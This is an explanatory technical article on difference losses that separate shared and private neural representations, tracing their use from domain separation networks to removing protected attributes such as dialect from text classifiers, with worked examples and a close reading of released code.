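# Difference losses for separating shared and private representations, and their use in removing protected attributes

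## Shared and private representations, protected attributes and leakage

A difference loss is a penalty used to train a neural network that turns each input into two lists of numbers, a *shared representation* and a *private representation*. The penalty grows with the overlap between them, which pushes the network to keep them separate. Only the shared representation goes to the classifier that performs the task. The private representation is meant to capture whatever is specific to one source of data or one group of people. Researchers first used the penalty in neural networks in 2016, to help image classifiers trained on one kind of picture work on another. They later applied it to protected attributes, which are personal properties, such as gender or race, that a system should not use or reveal.

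### A sentiment classifier that also encodes dialect

A program that labels tweets as positive or negative can have two parts. The encoder *h* reads the words of a tweet *x* and outputs a representation, a list of numbers of fixed length. The task classifier *c* receives only those numbers and outputs the label, so the prediction is *c*(*h*(*x*)). Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, built such a program with 300 numbers per tweet. They took the sentiment labels from happy and unhappy emojis, then deleted the emojis so that the program had to predict the label from the words.

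Each tweet also had a dialect label from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Blodgett and colleagues matched 59.2 million tweets to the racial make-up of the census block each was sent from, and fitted a model linking words to neighbourhoods. The spelling "iont" for "I don't" was more than 900 times as likely in the language the model linked to African-American neighbourhoods as in the rest. The labels separate African-American English (AAE) from Standard American English (SAE), but they don't identify race, because not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American, as Blodgett and colleagues point out. Elazar and Goldberg still used dialect as a proxy for race, and they call their data an extreme case because the labels depend partly on the words in the tweets.

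This encoder was not trained to represent dialect, but a new classifier that receives only the encoder's 300 numbers can guess the author's dialect group better than chance, which is called leakage.

One cause of leakage is correlation between the protected attribute and the task label. If 80% of the positive tweets come from one group, dialect helps predict sentiment, so training encourages the encoder to keep it. When Elazar and Goldberg skewed their data in this way, leakage rose for every pairing of task and attribute they tried. But leakage also occurred with balanced data, where dialect carries no information about the sentiment label.

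Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, call this second phenomenon overlearning. Their explanation is that features good for one task are often good for many. They compared face networks trained to recognise gender with networks trained to recognise race or identity. The lower layers learned very similar features early in training, although the labels were almost uncorrelated in the data. They conjecture that complicated training data push a network towards general features. In support, they show that a gender classifier trained on photos of 500 people ended up further from its random starting point than one trained on equally many photos of 50 people. That is weak evidence for the conjecture, but they observed the similarity of the lower layers directly. The same explanation plausibly applies to the tweet case. To read "ain't nobody" correctly, an encoder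 needs numbers that respond to the construction, and those numbers also separate people who use it from people who don't.

Two harms can follow. The first is exposure, where whoever holds the representation can infer the attribute without seeing the text. This matters when a phone computes the representation and sends it to a server for the remaining processing, or when a company stores vectors under looser rules than documents. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, audited a language model that summarises hospital notes for traces of the race recorded in the patient's file. They trained one of the model's vectors until race was close to unrecoverable from it, but race could still be recovered from another vector in the same model and from the written summaries.

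The second harm is a prediction that depends on the attribute. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six language models gave the AAE and SAE versions of the same tweet different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, or 13% to 48% after a control for translation errors. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), one emotion classifier's false-positive rate was 25% on texts with little dialect and 60% on texts with a lot of it. Neither result shows that a dialect signal in the representation caused these differences. The models may instead be worse at interpreting AAE, in which case removing the signal would not help.

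### The adversary and the attacker

Leaving the attribute out of the input doesn't solve the problem, because other parts of the input carry it. The tweets, for example, had no dialect column, but their text still carries dialect. A common remedy is to train a classifier, called an adversary, to predict the attribute from the representation, while training the encoder to make the classifier fail.

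Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, worked out a simple way to train both sides at once. Their goal was to make an image classifier work in a new domain, for example on real photographs after training on synthetic ones, and their adversary guessed the domain. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, brought the adversary to protected attributes, remarking that the groups can be thought of as domains. For the tweets, one round of training with gradient reversal goes like this:

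1. The encoder turns a batch of tweets into representations. From these the task classifier predicts sentiment, with error $L_y$, and the adversary predicts dialect, with error $L_d$.
2. The training procedure computes gradients, which give the direction in which each weight in the network would change each error.
3. The task classifier's weights move so as to lower $L_y$, and the adversary's weights so as to lower $L_d$.
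4. On its way back to the encoder, the gradient of $L_d$ passes through a gradient reversal layer, which multiplies it by $-\lambda$.

The encoder's weights $\theta$ therefore change according to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets how much hiding dialect counts against predicting sentiment. Without the minus sign in front of $\lambda$, the encoder would learn to help the adversary. In the forward direction the layer does nothing at all. The journal version, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), accordingly defines it by two equations that no real function satisfies together, $R(x) = x$ and $dR/dx = -I$, with $I$ the identity matrix. The sentiment error has to stay in the objective because an encoder that outputs the same numbers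 for every tweet would beat any adversary and be useless.

An attacker is also a classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation, and it may have the same architecture as the adversary. But the attacker is trained after the encoder is frozen, so the encoder can't adapt to it. This makes the attacker's accuracy far more informative than the adversary's. If the adversary is at chance level, the encoder may have removed dialect from the representation, or it may only have kept changing how it encodes dialect so that this particular adversary can't detect it. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's runs, the adversary had 49% accuracy, but a new attacker with the same architecture reached 56% on the same tweets.

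A failed attack doesn't show that a different attacker would also fail. Song and Shmatikov recovered much more from adversarially trained representations than an earlier evaluation had. They attribute this to the earlier evaluation's use of logistic regression, a weaker model than the adversary used in training. More generally, *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) criticizes earlier empirical methods for relying on a particular learner having failed to be unfair.

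An attacker's accuracy should also be compared with the right baseline, which is 50% when the data are balanced. If 80% of positive tweets come from one group and 80% of negative tweets from the other, someone who knows the sentiment label can guess the group correctly 80% of the time without using the representation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this imputation and distinguishes it from conditional leakage, which is the information about the group that the representation adds among tweets with the same sentiment label. Elazar and Goldberg avoided the problem by training and testing their attackers on balanced data, even when the encoder's training data were skewed.

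### Three meanings of "removed"

A claim that a method has removed dialect from the representation can mean at least three things.

The strongest condition is *independence*, which means that the representations of AAE and SAE tweets have the same distribution. The mutual information between representation and dialect is then zero, so no attacker of any size can predict dialect better than the baseline.

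A weaker meaning is *guardedness*, which *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines relative to a family of predictors. A representation is guarded if no predictor in the family predicts the attribute better than one that ignores the representation, though the 2022 definition allows a slight improvement. *LEACE* (2023) treats linear predictors scored by any convex loss, including the usual training losses. For two groups, this linear guardedness holds exactly when both have the same average representation.

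The third meaning, *equal treatment*, concerns the predictions, not the representation. One version, demographic parity, requires the classifier to label the same share of each group's tweets as positive. Another requires it to label the same share of each group's truly positive tweets as positive. The difference between the groups' shares in this second version is the true-positive-rate gap.

Independence implies guardedness against every family of predictors. It also implies demographic parity, because anything computed from a representation independent of dialect is also independent of dialect. Beyond these implications, one property can often hold without the others.

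Suppose the representation has two numbers. AAE tweets are split equally between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and SAE tweets between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the representation is linearly guarded. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every AAE tweet and −1 for every SAE tweet, so its sign always reveals the dialect. Ravfogel and colleagues use a similar four-cluster example to show that a linear classifier with four output classes can reveal the attribute completely, because its output identifies the cluster.

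Even a two-way linear sentiment classifier can treat the two groups differently here. If it labels a tweet positive when the two numbers add up to more than 1, it labels half of the AAE tweets positive and none of the SAE tweets. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a safety result for two-way classifiers, but only for predictors that can output just two probability values, and under that condition these four clusters would not count as guarded. Edwards and Storkey show that if the task classifier belongs to the adversary's class, the gap in positive predictions cannot exceed the largest gap that any rule in that class could produce, but equal averages do not control that largest gap.

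Conversely, predictions can satisfy demographic parity even when the representation reveals every author's dialect. This happens if one of the 300 numbers in the representation encodes dialect, the task classifier gives that number zero weight, and the remaining numbers are independent of dialect.

Independence does not guarantee equal true-positive rates either. Suppose the representation only records whether a tweet contains some word, and the classifier calls the tweet positive if it does. Half the tweets in each group contain the word and half are truly positive, but the word is a better sign of good mood in SAE than in AAE:

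| Group | Truly positive tweets labelled positive | Truly negative tweets labelled positive | All tweets labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| AAE | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The representation is independent of dialect, but the true-positive-rate gap is 30 points. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that on balanced data a guarded classifier, by which they mean one whose representation is independent of the attribute, must also have equal true-positive rates. They correctly show that the sum of the two middle columns must be the same in each group, but it does not follow, as they conclude, that each column must be equal across groups.

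All three properties also depend on the particular population of tweets. According to *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021), no representation can guarantee demographic parity if it is designed without access to the data later used to judge its fairness.

### Splitting representations before deep learning

The idea of two separate representations comes from multi-view learning, which studies data that record the same thing in several ways, such as a photograph of a person and a measurement of their pose. An older technique, canonical correlation analysis, finds the directions in which two views vary together. *Ambiguity Modeling* (Ek, 2008) added private directions for each view, which capture the most remaining variance while being orthogonal to the correlated directions.

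Salzmann, Ek and colleagues (2010), in *Factorized Orthogonal Latent Spaces*, turned orthogonality into a penalty. Let $X$ be a table with one row per example and one column per shared feature, and $Z^{(i)}$ the same kind of table for the private features of view $i$. They add to the model's ordinary loss

$$\alpha \sum_i \Big( \lVert X^\top Z^{(i)} \rVert_F^2 + \sum_{j>i} \lVert (Z^{(i)})^\top Z^{(j)} \rVert_F^2 \Big).$$

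Each entry of $X^\top Z^{(i)}$ is the product of one shared feature and one private feature, summed over examples. The squared Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$, is the sum of the squared entries. The second term is the same calculation for pairs of private spaces, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the whole expression.

Shrinking every feature to zero trivially minimises the penalty, and a further term that favours few dimensions also encourages this shrinking. Salzmann and colleagues therefore add a penalty on any change in the total "energy" of the features (the sum of their squared singular values) relative to the original data.

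Points on a circle illustrate the result. One view records the horizontal position and the other the vertical, so knowing one position narrows the other to at most two values. The model learned one shared dimension for the common information and one private dimension per view for what stayed ambiguous. On the harder problem of estimating body pose from video, the penalised models beat models with only a shared space and two earlier shared-private methods. On the walking sequence, though, looking up several similar images worked better still.

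Jia, Salzmann and Darrell soon proposed an alternative to the penalty in *Factorized Latent Spaces with Structured Sparsity*, because the existing objectives were non-convex, which makes the best solution hard to find. A 2012 paper, *Manifold Relevance Determination*, objected that the 2010 penalty terms added several parameters and were "motivated out of necessity rather than principle".

Salzmann and colleagues used private spaces to hold detail useful for reconstructing each view, not to hide information. Their objective included no attribute label, and they measured success by the error in the estimated pose. In *Domain Separation Networks*, Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016) credit this work as an inspiration for their shared and private neural encoders. Applied to the tweets, the design would encode sentiment in the shared representation and dialect in the private one, with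 a penalty on their overlap to keep dialect information from the task classifier.

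## How the difference loss works in domain separation networks

Bousmalis and colleagues designed their network for images and did not address protected attributes. They wanted to keep information about the domain, meaning the kind of picture, from reaching the classifier. In one experiment, the source domain was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits on a plain background. The target domain was MNIST-M, where each digit is formed by inverting the colours of part of a photograph. The network received digit labels only for the MNIST images and had to learn to classify the digits in MNIST-M. They assumed that the two domains differ mainly in low-level properties, such as noise, lighting and colour, and contain the same classes.

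Gradient reversal could already train an encoder to hide the domain from an adversary. Bousmalis and colleagues kept that step but thought it was not enough, because noise correlated with the useful content can still contaminate the representation. They therefore gave the domain-specific content a separate representation.

### One shared encoder, two private encoders and a decoder

The shared encoder $E_c$ processes images from both domains with the same weights (the *c* stands for "common"). Each domain also has its own private encoder, $E_p^s$ for the source and $E_p^t$ for the target. An image $x$ therefore yields a shared representation $h_c$ and a private representation $h_p$, from which the network computes two outputs:

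$$\hat y = G(h_c), \qquad \hat x = D(h_c + h_p).$$

The classifier $G$ predicts the digit from the shared representation alone. The decoder $D$, a single network for both domains, is trained to reconstruct the image from the sum of the shared and private representations.

Adding the shared and private encoders' outputs requires two lists of the same length, which is 100 numbers each in the digit network that Bousmalis and colleagues released. Addition also hides how much each encoder contributed, since 3 + 2 and 1 + 4 both reach the decoder as 5. The decoder can recover both contributions only if the encoders use different positions in the list, or at least different combinations of positions. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Unsupervised Adaptation with Domain Separation Networks for Robust Speech Recognition* by joining the two lists end to end.

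The finished system needs only $E_c$ and $G$, so the private encoders and the decoder are used only in training. One reviewer of the paper by Bousmalis and colleagues wondered how the private space contributes. It can do so only through the shared encoder's weights. Meng and colleagues write the update of those weights as a sum of four gradients. Two of these, the gradients of the difference loss and the reconstruction loss, depend on the private representation.

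The decoder can also produce an image from one representation alone, with the other replaced by zeros. For MNIST-M, the shared representation produced images much like MNIST digits, and the private one produced the backgrounds. These images show what this decoder extracts from each representation, but another network might extract more.

### The four terms of the loss

Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{recon}} + \beta L_{\text{difference}} + \gamma L_{\text{similarity}},$$

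where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights that the researcher chooses.

The task loss is the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that $G$ gives to the correct digit, summed over the labelled source images. It trains the shared representation to keep the information that identifies the digit.

The similarity loss prevents the shared representation from revealing the domain. Bousmalis and colleagues tried two versions. One is an adversary with gradient reversal that guesses the domain from $h_c$. The other, maximum mean discrepancy, needs no adversary. It uses a function $\kappa$ that is large when two vectors are close together, and computes

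$$\overline{\kappa(s,s')} - 2\,\overline{\kappa(s,t)} + \overline{\kappa(t,t')},$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are shared vectors of source images, $t$ and $t'$ are shared vectors of target images, and the bars denote averages over pairs. The result is near zero when pairs from different domains are as close as pairs from the same domain. The right distance scale changes during training, so they combined 19 versions of $\kappa$, with widths from a millionth to a million. The adversary still gave higher accuracy in every experiment.

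The difference loss discourages the private encoder from encoding the same information as the shared encoder. Without it, the private encoder could represent the whole image, including the digit, and the decoder would work just as well.

But a private encoder can trivially minimize the difference loss by outputting zeros for every image, because zeros don't overlap with the shared representation. The reconstruction loss discourages this. In the update rules of Meng and colleagues, the private encoders' weights receive gradients only from these two losses, so without the reconstruction loss nothing would penalize an empty private representation. When the reconstruction loss is included and the private representation is empty, the decoder has to reconstruct the photographic backgrounds from the shared representation, which the similarity loss discourages from containing them.

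For an image with $k$ pixels the reconstruction loss is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2-\frac{1}{k^2}\Big(\sum_i (x_i-\hat x_i)\Big)^2 .$$

The reconstruction loss is the mean squared error minus the square of the mean error. If every pixel is too bright by 0.2, both terms equal 0.04 and the loss is zero, so the network can reproduce shapes without using capacity to model absolute brightness. Bousmalis and colleagues call the loss scale-invariant, although on raw pixel values it is invariant to adding a constant rather than to scaling.

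The opposite failure is also possible, where the private encoders do all the reconstruction and the shared representation becomes a constant. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2016) warn of this in *Deep Variational Canonical Correlation Analysis*, for a related network that learns without labels. In a domain separation network, the task loss prevents this failure, at least for the information that the classifier needs.

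### The penalty on a batch of four images

The difference loss applies to a batch, a small set of images that the network processes together. Let $H_c^s$ be a matrix with one row for each source image in the batch and one column for each shared feature, so that each row is one image's shared representation. Let $H_p^s$ contain the private representations of the same images in the same order, and let $H_c^t$ and $H_p^t$ be the corresponding matrices for the target images. Then

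$$L_{\text{difference}} = \big\lVert H_c^{s\top} H_p^s \big\rVert_F^2 + \big\lVert H_c^{t\top} H_p^t \big\rVert_F^2 .$$

The symbol $\top$ denotes the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. As in the penalty of Salzmann and colleagues, each entry of $H_c^\top H_p$ is the product of one shared and one private feature, summed over the images. The squared norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ adds up the squares of these entries. If the features have mean zero over the batch, dividing $H_c^\top H_p$ by the number of images gives the *cross-covariance*, the table of covariances between each shared and each private feature.

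Take four images from one domain, with two shared features that record the digit. The private representation is a single number, which records the background in case A and the digit in case B:

| Image | Shared | Private, case A | Private, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on a light background | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 on a dark background | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| 8 on a light background | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
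| 8 on a dark background | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

In case A, multiplying the first shared feature by the private number and summing over the batch gives 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 = 0. The second shared feature gives 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the penalty is 0. In case B, the two sums are 2 and −2, so the penalty is 2² + (−2)² = 8.

The same quantity can be written as a sum over pairs of images. If $c_i$ and $p_i$ are the shared and private vectors of image $i$, then

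$$\lVert H_c^\top H_p \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} (c_i\cdot c_j)(p_i\cdot p_j).$$

The dot product of two vectors is positive when they point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. The penalty is therefore high when images with similar shared vectors also have similar private vectors. In case A, pairing each image with itself contributes 4 in total. Pairing each digit's two images with each other contributes −4, because they have the same shared vector and opposite private numbers.

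A reviewer of the paper by Bousmalis and colleagues thought the transpose was misplaced and the loss should use $HH^\top$. The product $H_c H_p^\top$ would compare the shared vectors directly with the private vectors, and it could be zero even when both contain the same information. Suppose $d$ is 1 for a 3 and −1 for an 8, the shared vector is $(d, 0)$, and the private vector is $(0, d)$. Every shared vector is perpendicular to every private vector, so the product is zero even though both vectors reveal the digit. The printed formula gives 16 for a batch of four such images, so it detects the duplication and is the better choice for this purpose.

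### What a gradient step does

To find how the penalty changes the shared representations, write $M = H_c^\top H_p$. The entry for shared feature $k$ and private feature $l$ is $M_{kl} = \sum_i c_{ik}p_{il}$, and the penalty for one domain is $\sum_{k,l} M_{kl}^2$. Changing the number $c_{ik}$ affects only row $k$ of $M$, so

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial c_{ik}}\sum_{k',l} M_{k'l}^2 = 2\sum_l M_{kl}\,p_{il}.$$

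Collecting these derivatives into a matrix gives

$$\frac{\partial \lVert H_c^\top H_p \rVert_F^2}{\partial H_c} = 2H_pH_p^\top H_c .$$

The row for image $i$ is $2\sum_j (p_i\cdot p_j)\,c_j$. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this row from $c_i$. This moves an image's shared vector away from the shared vectors of images with similar private vectors, and towards those of images with opposite private vectors. The sum also includes the image's own term, which shrinks its shared vector.

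In case B, the gradient is (4, −4) for each image of a 3 and (−4, 4) for each image of an 8. A step of size 1/8 changes all four shared vectors to (0.5, 0.5). The penalty falls from 8 to 0, and the digits can no longer be told apart from the shared representation.

That would badly hurt the classifier, but the penalty can also fall through changes to the private representation. The gradient with respect to the private matrix is $2H_cH_c^\top H_p$, which in case B is 4 for the 3s and −4 for the 8s. If only the private numbers change, a gradient descent step of size 1/4 sets them all to zero, and the shared representation still encodes the digit.

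The difference loss is symmetric, so the other losses determine which representation loses the information they share. Removing digit information from the shared representation would increase the task loss, so the private encoder should drop it instead. Reconstruction requires background information in at least one representation. This should be the private one, because MNIST images have no photographic backgrounds, and the adversary could use any background information in the shared representation to recognise MNIST-M, which would increase the similarity loss. In training, all the gradients act at once and change the encoders' weights rather than the vectors directly, so a single step rarely separates the information this cleanly.

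### Batches of 32 and the training settings

Each training step used 32 images from each domain. Bousmalis and colleagues left the adaptation losses off for the first 10,000 steps so that they would not interfere as the network began learning the main task. The supplement to their preprint gives a weight $\beta$ of 0.05 to 0.075 for the difference loss. The reconstruction weight $\alpha$ was between 0.01 and 0.15, and the similarity weight $\gamma$ was between 0.25 and 0.3. The learning rate started at 0.01.

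They chose these settings using labelled target images, 1,000 in each digit experiment. They had also tried a selection method that needs no target labels, but its results did not always match test accuracy. One reviewer objected that 1,000 labelled digits are enough to train a strong classifier directly.

With only 32 images per domain, the penalty will rarely reach exactly zero. If $H_c^\top H_p = 0$, every column of $H_c$ is perpendicular to every column of $H_p$. Each column is a list of 32 numbers, one per image, so all the columns lie in a 32-dimensional space. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its columns span. Two perpendicular sets of directions in a 32-dimensional space can contain at most 32 independent directions between them, which means that

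$$\operatorname{rank}(H_c) + \operatorname{rank}(H_p) \le 32 .$$

Two encoders with 100 features each, applied to 32 different images, typically produce matrices that each have rank close to 32, for a total near 64. A loss of exactly zero would require much simpler representations, with ranks that total at most 32. For example, a shared representation that depended only on which of the ten digits an image shows would have rank at most 10. If it had rank 10, the private matrix could have rank at most 22.

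This obstacle comes from the batch size. Over tens of thousands of images, all 100 shared features could be uncorrelated with all 100 private features, but almost every batch of 32 would still show some correlation by chance. The loss therefore penalizes chance correlations as well as real ones.

### What the released code computes

The printed formula multiplies the representations exactly as the encoders produce them. The published version by Bousmalis and colleagues has a footnote which adds that the matrices have "zero mean and unit l2 norm", but the August 2016 preprint does not. The footnote also leaves open whether the norm refers to rows, columns or the whole matrix. The TensorFlow code that Bousmalis and colleagues released settles the question. For each domain separately, it carries out these steps:

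1. It subtracts from every feature that feature's mean over the batch.
2. It divides each image's row by the row's length, so that every shared vector and every private vector has length 1.
3. It multiplies the two matrices, as in the formula.
4. It averages the squared entries, where the formula adds them, and multiplies the result by the weight.

Centring matters because both encoders end in rectified linear units, which never output negative numbers. A reviewer of the paper by Bousmalis and colleagues argued that the penalty could not work with such units, because the products cannot cancel and their sum is zero only if, for every image, at least one of the two numbers is zero. This is correct for the printed formula. In the batch of four, a private number equal to 1 for every image would carry no information, yet the printed penalty would be 8, the same as for a copy of the digit. Centring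 changes this constant to 0, so the penalty is also 0.

Meng and colleagues print the formula without centring. Their private encoders end in sigmoid units, whose outputs are always positive, and their shared encoder's outputs are always positive too. If they applied the formula as printed, the loss could never reach zero, and the network could only bring it close by making the outputs small.

Dividing each row by its length also stops the network from lowering the penalty just by making the shared numbers smaller. In the printed formula, halving every shared number cuts the penalty to a quarter, and the classifier can compensate by doubling its weights. The entries of the resulting matrix are not correlations, although the code names it `correlation_matrix`, because the code divides each image's vector by its length rather than each feature by its spread over the batch. They are not exact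 covariances either, because the rescaling can shift the feature means away from zero again. For the batch of four, the code still gives 0 in case A and 8 in case B.

Averaging the squared entries instead of summing them makes the penalty much weaker. With 32 images and rows of length 1, the sum cannot exceed 32² = 1,024. With 100 shared and 100 private features there are 10,000 entries, so the average cannot exceed about 0.10 per domain, and it would be about 0.003 for representations that point in unrelated random directions. If the published weights of 0.05 to 0.075 belong to the averaged version, the difference loss adds at most about 0.015 to the total loss over both domains. An adversary at chance level contributes about 0.17 with a similarity weight of 0.25. This does not prove that the penalty was too weak to matter, because a small loss can still have a large gradient. But using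 the same weight in a program that sums the squared entries would make the penalty 10,000 times as strong.

Because the code centres each domain separately, the difference loss also cannot detect a feature that only identifies the domain. Suppose one shared feature is 1 for every source image and 0 for every target image. Centring turns it into zeros in both domains, so it contributes nothing to any entry, even though an adversary could easily classify the domain from it. In this design, the difference loss acts on what varies within a domain, such as the backgrounds of MNIST-M images, and only the similarity loss compares the domains.

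The instructions in the code repository, *domain_adaptation*, give a sample command for training on MNIST and MNIST-M that includes the option `--nouse_separation`. This option skips the private encoders, the decoder, the reconstruction loss and the difference loss, so the command trains only a classifier with an adversary and does not reproduce the full method.

### A normalised score for overlap

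The raw penalty is a poor measure for comparing networks because it depends on the scale of the representations. Wang and colleagues measured overlap with a normalised score,

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert H_p^\top H_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_p\rVert_F^2\,\lVert H_c\rVert_F^2}.$$

Doubling either matrix leaves the score unchanged. If neither matrix is empty, the score is zero exactly when the penalty is zero. They say that two almost identical matrices score 1, but this is true only when both have rank one, or nearly so. If both matrices equal the shared matrix from the batch of four, the score is 8 / (4 × 4) = 0.5. More generally, two identical sets of $r$ perpendicular features of equal strength score $1/r$. With 30 features, complete duplication could give a score as low as 0.03, so a low score does not by itself show that two representations differ.

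The score is more useful for comparing networks of the same size. Wang and colleagues tracked the score on pairs of digit images that showed the same digit in different styles. They trained one network with dropout, which randomly sets features to zero during training, and one without. Dropout lowered the overlap even though neither network used the difference loss. They also tried the difference loss, but dropout gave better results.

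## How the loss is adapted to isolate a protected attribute

Researchers who apply the method to people treat groups as domains, so AAE and SAE tweets replace MNIST and MNIST-M images. The network of Bousmalis and colleagues needs changes for this purpose because it has a separate private encoder for each domain, and none of its losses requires a private representation to reveal the domain. The difference loss in its released code also doesn't penalize shared features that only mark the domain, which are the features that most need to be removed when the domain is a protected attribute.

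The adapted design uses a single private encoder for every tweet and computes the difference loss over batches that mix both groups. It also adds a classifier that predicts the dialect label from the private representation, and the classifier's error trains the private encoder. This training should lead the private encoder to capture dialect information, while the difference loss should keep that information out of the shared representation.

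In domain separation networks, the reconstruction loss keeps the private representation from becoming empty. Predicting the dialect label can also prevent this here, but it requires only enough information to get the label right, while reconstruction requires everything about the tweet.

### Shared and private encoders for text

*Adversarial Multi-task Learning for Text Classification* (Liu, Qiu and Huang, 2017) describes an early text model with a difference loss, applied to review domains rather than author attributes. The model classified reviews as positive or negative in 16 domains, including books, films and baby products. The paper gives the example of "infantile", which is an insult in a film review but neutral in a review of a baby product. Each domain had its own private encoder, and the classifier received the shared and private representations concatenated. This suits reviews,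 where knowing the domain helps, but a tweet classifier built the same way, with dialect in place of domain, would receive the dialect information directly.

Li, Baldwin and Cohn published two relevant papers in 2018, neither of which used a difference loss. *What's in a Domain?* (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018) combined shared and private encoders with an adversary that predicted the domain from the shared representation. In one version, a single private encoder learned to predict the domain, as in the adapted design above. But its objective contained only the task, adversary and domain classifier errors, with no penalty on overlap between the shared and private representations.

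Li and colleagues tested this version on identifying the language of documents from seven held-out datasets. Average accuracy was 93.3% without the two domain losses and 94.4% with them, compared with 92.7% for an ordinary network. A version with one private encoder per domain, plus an adversary, reached 94.9%. This is evidence that the split helps with unfamiliar text, but it doesn't show that the shared representation hides the domain, because the classifier again read both representations and they did not try to recover the domain from the shared one.

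*Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018) tried to hide the gender, age and location of people who wrote online reviews. It used a single representation, with one adversary per attribute, so there was no private encoder for a difference loss to act on. With an adversary for location alone, accuracy at guessing the reviewer's country fell from 53.4% to 22.1%, where chance is 20%. With adversaries for all three attributes, it was 28.1%. These figures come from the adversaries rather than from attackers trained afterwards, so they may well overstate the privacy gained.

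*FairRec* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines a private encoder trained on attribute labels, an adversary on the shared representation, and a penalty on overlap between the shared and private representations. It recommends news articles based on a user's past clicks and is designed to keep gender from determining the results. Wu and colleagues argue that an adversary alone is not enough, because the encoder only has to fool one imperfect classifier, whose boundary between the groups differs from the real one. The overlap penalty is meant to remove what the adversary misses.

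During training, their system scores articles using the sum of the shared and private vectors, since both contain information about the user's interests. When it ranks articles for users, it drops the private vector. They acknowledge in a footnote that interests unrelated to gender may also end up in the private vector. Any interests captured only in that vector do not affect the ranking.

### One training step for the tweet classifier

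Suppose that the sentiment classifier reads only the shared representation, and that the two encoders have no weights in common. The encoders and their sentiment and dialect classifiers minimise

$$L = L_y + \lambda_a L_a + \lambda_D L_{\text{difference}} - \lambda_d L_d .$$

As before, $L_y$ is the sentiment error and $L_d$ is the adversary's error. $L_a$ is the error in predicting dialect from the private representation. Wu and colleagues use a loss of this form with all three weights set to 0.5, but their task loss also trains the private encoder through the sum.

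For each batch, both encoders process every tweet, the three classifiers make their predictions, and the program computes the difference loss from the two tables of representations. Each term then changes only the weights that it depends on:

| Term | Shared encoder | Private encoder | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment error | Lowers it | No effect | Sentiment classifier lowers it |
| Dialect error, private | No effect | Lowers it | Dialect classifier lowers it |
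| Adversary's error | Raises it | No effect | Adversary lowers it |
| Difference loss | Lowers it | Lowers it | None |

The difference loss is the only term that connects the two encoders. Without it, the private encoder would not influence the shared one, and deleting the private branch would not change the sentiment classifier.

For example, a batch might contain two AAE tweets and two SAE tweets, with a private encoder that already outputs 1 for each AAE tweet and −1 for each SAE tweet. One shared feature, which responds to informal spelling, is 1 and 0.6 for the AAE tweets and 0.2 and 0.2 for the SAE tweets. Multiplying each value by the private encoder's output and summing gives 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2, and the penalty is its square, 1.44. The gradient is 2.4 for each AAE value and −2.4 for each SAE value, so a gradient descent step of size 1/8 changes the four values to 0.7, 0.3,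 0.5 and 0.5.

Both groups now average 0.5, so the penalty is zero. The two AAE tweets still differ by 0.4. When the private representation marks dialect this cleanly, the difference loss amounts to a penalty on the gap between the groups' average shared representations.

The penalty also pushes the private numbers of the two groups closer together, which would weaken the dialect signal there, but minimizing the dialect error counteracts this. If dialect and sentiment are correlated in the training data, minimizing the sentiment error $L_y$ may likewise pull the group averages of the shared feature apart again. How much dialect information stays in the shared feature then depends on the weights.

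### What has to be true for the design to work

The private encoder has to capture everything that the tweet reveals about dialect, but the dialect error does little to make it do so. If spelling is enough to predict the label, the error is already low, and encoding grammar as well barely reduces it. The difference loss can then fail to penalize a grammatical cue in the shared representation if that cue doesn't vary with the spelling cue, as might happen in short tweets that have room for only one of them.

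Missing labels make this worse. Only 4,228 of the 10,000 users in Wu and colleagues' data had given their gender, and the attribute and adversarial losses were switched off for the rest. Some designs have no attribute loss on the private side. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a text sanitiser whose printed training loss has no term that makes the "style" representation predict the source.

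*The penalty has to detect every form of overlap.* The cross-covariance detects only linear relationships, so it would miss the dialect information in the four clusters described earlier.

Several adaptations use an even weaker test. Wu and colleagues penalise the cosine of the angle between each user's shared and private vectors. That penalty would be zero for the duplicated vectors (*d*, 0) and (0, *d*) in the previous section. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *On Fairness of Medical Image Classification with Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, point out that the coordinates of two encoders need not correspond, so constraining the angle between their outputs does not straightforwardly separate the two representations.

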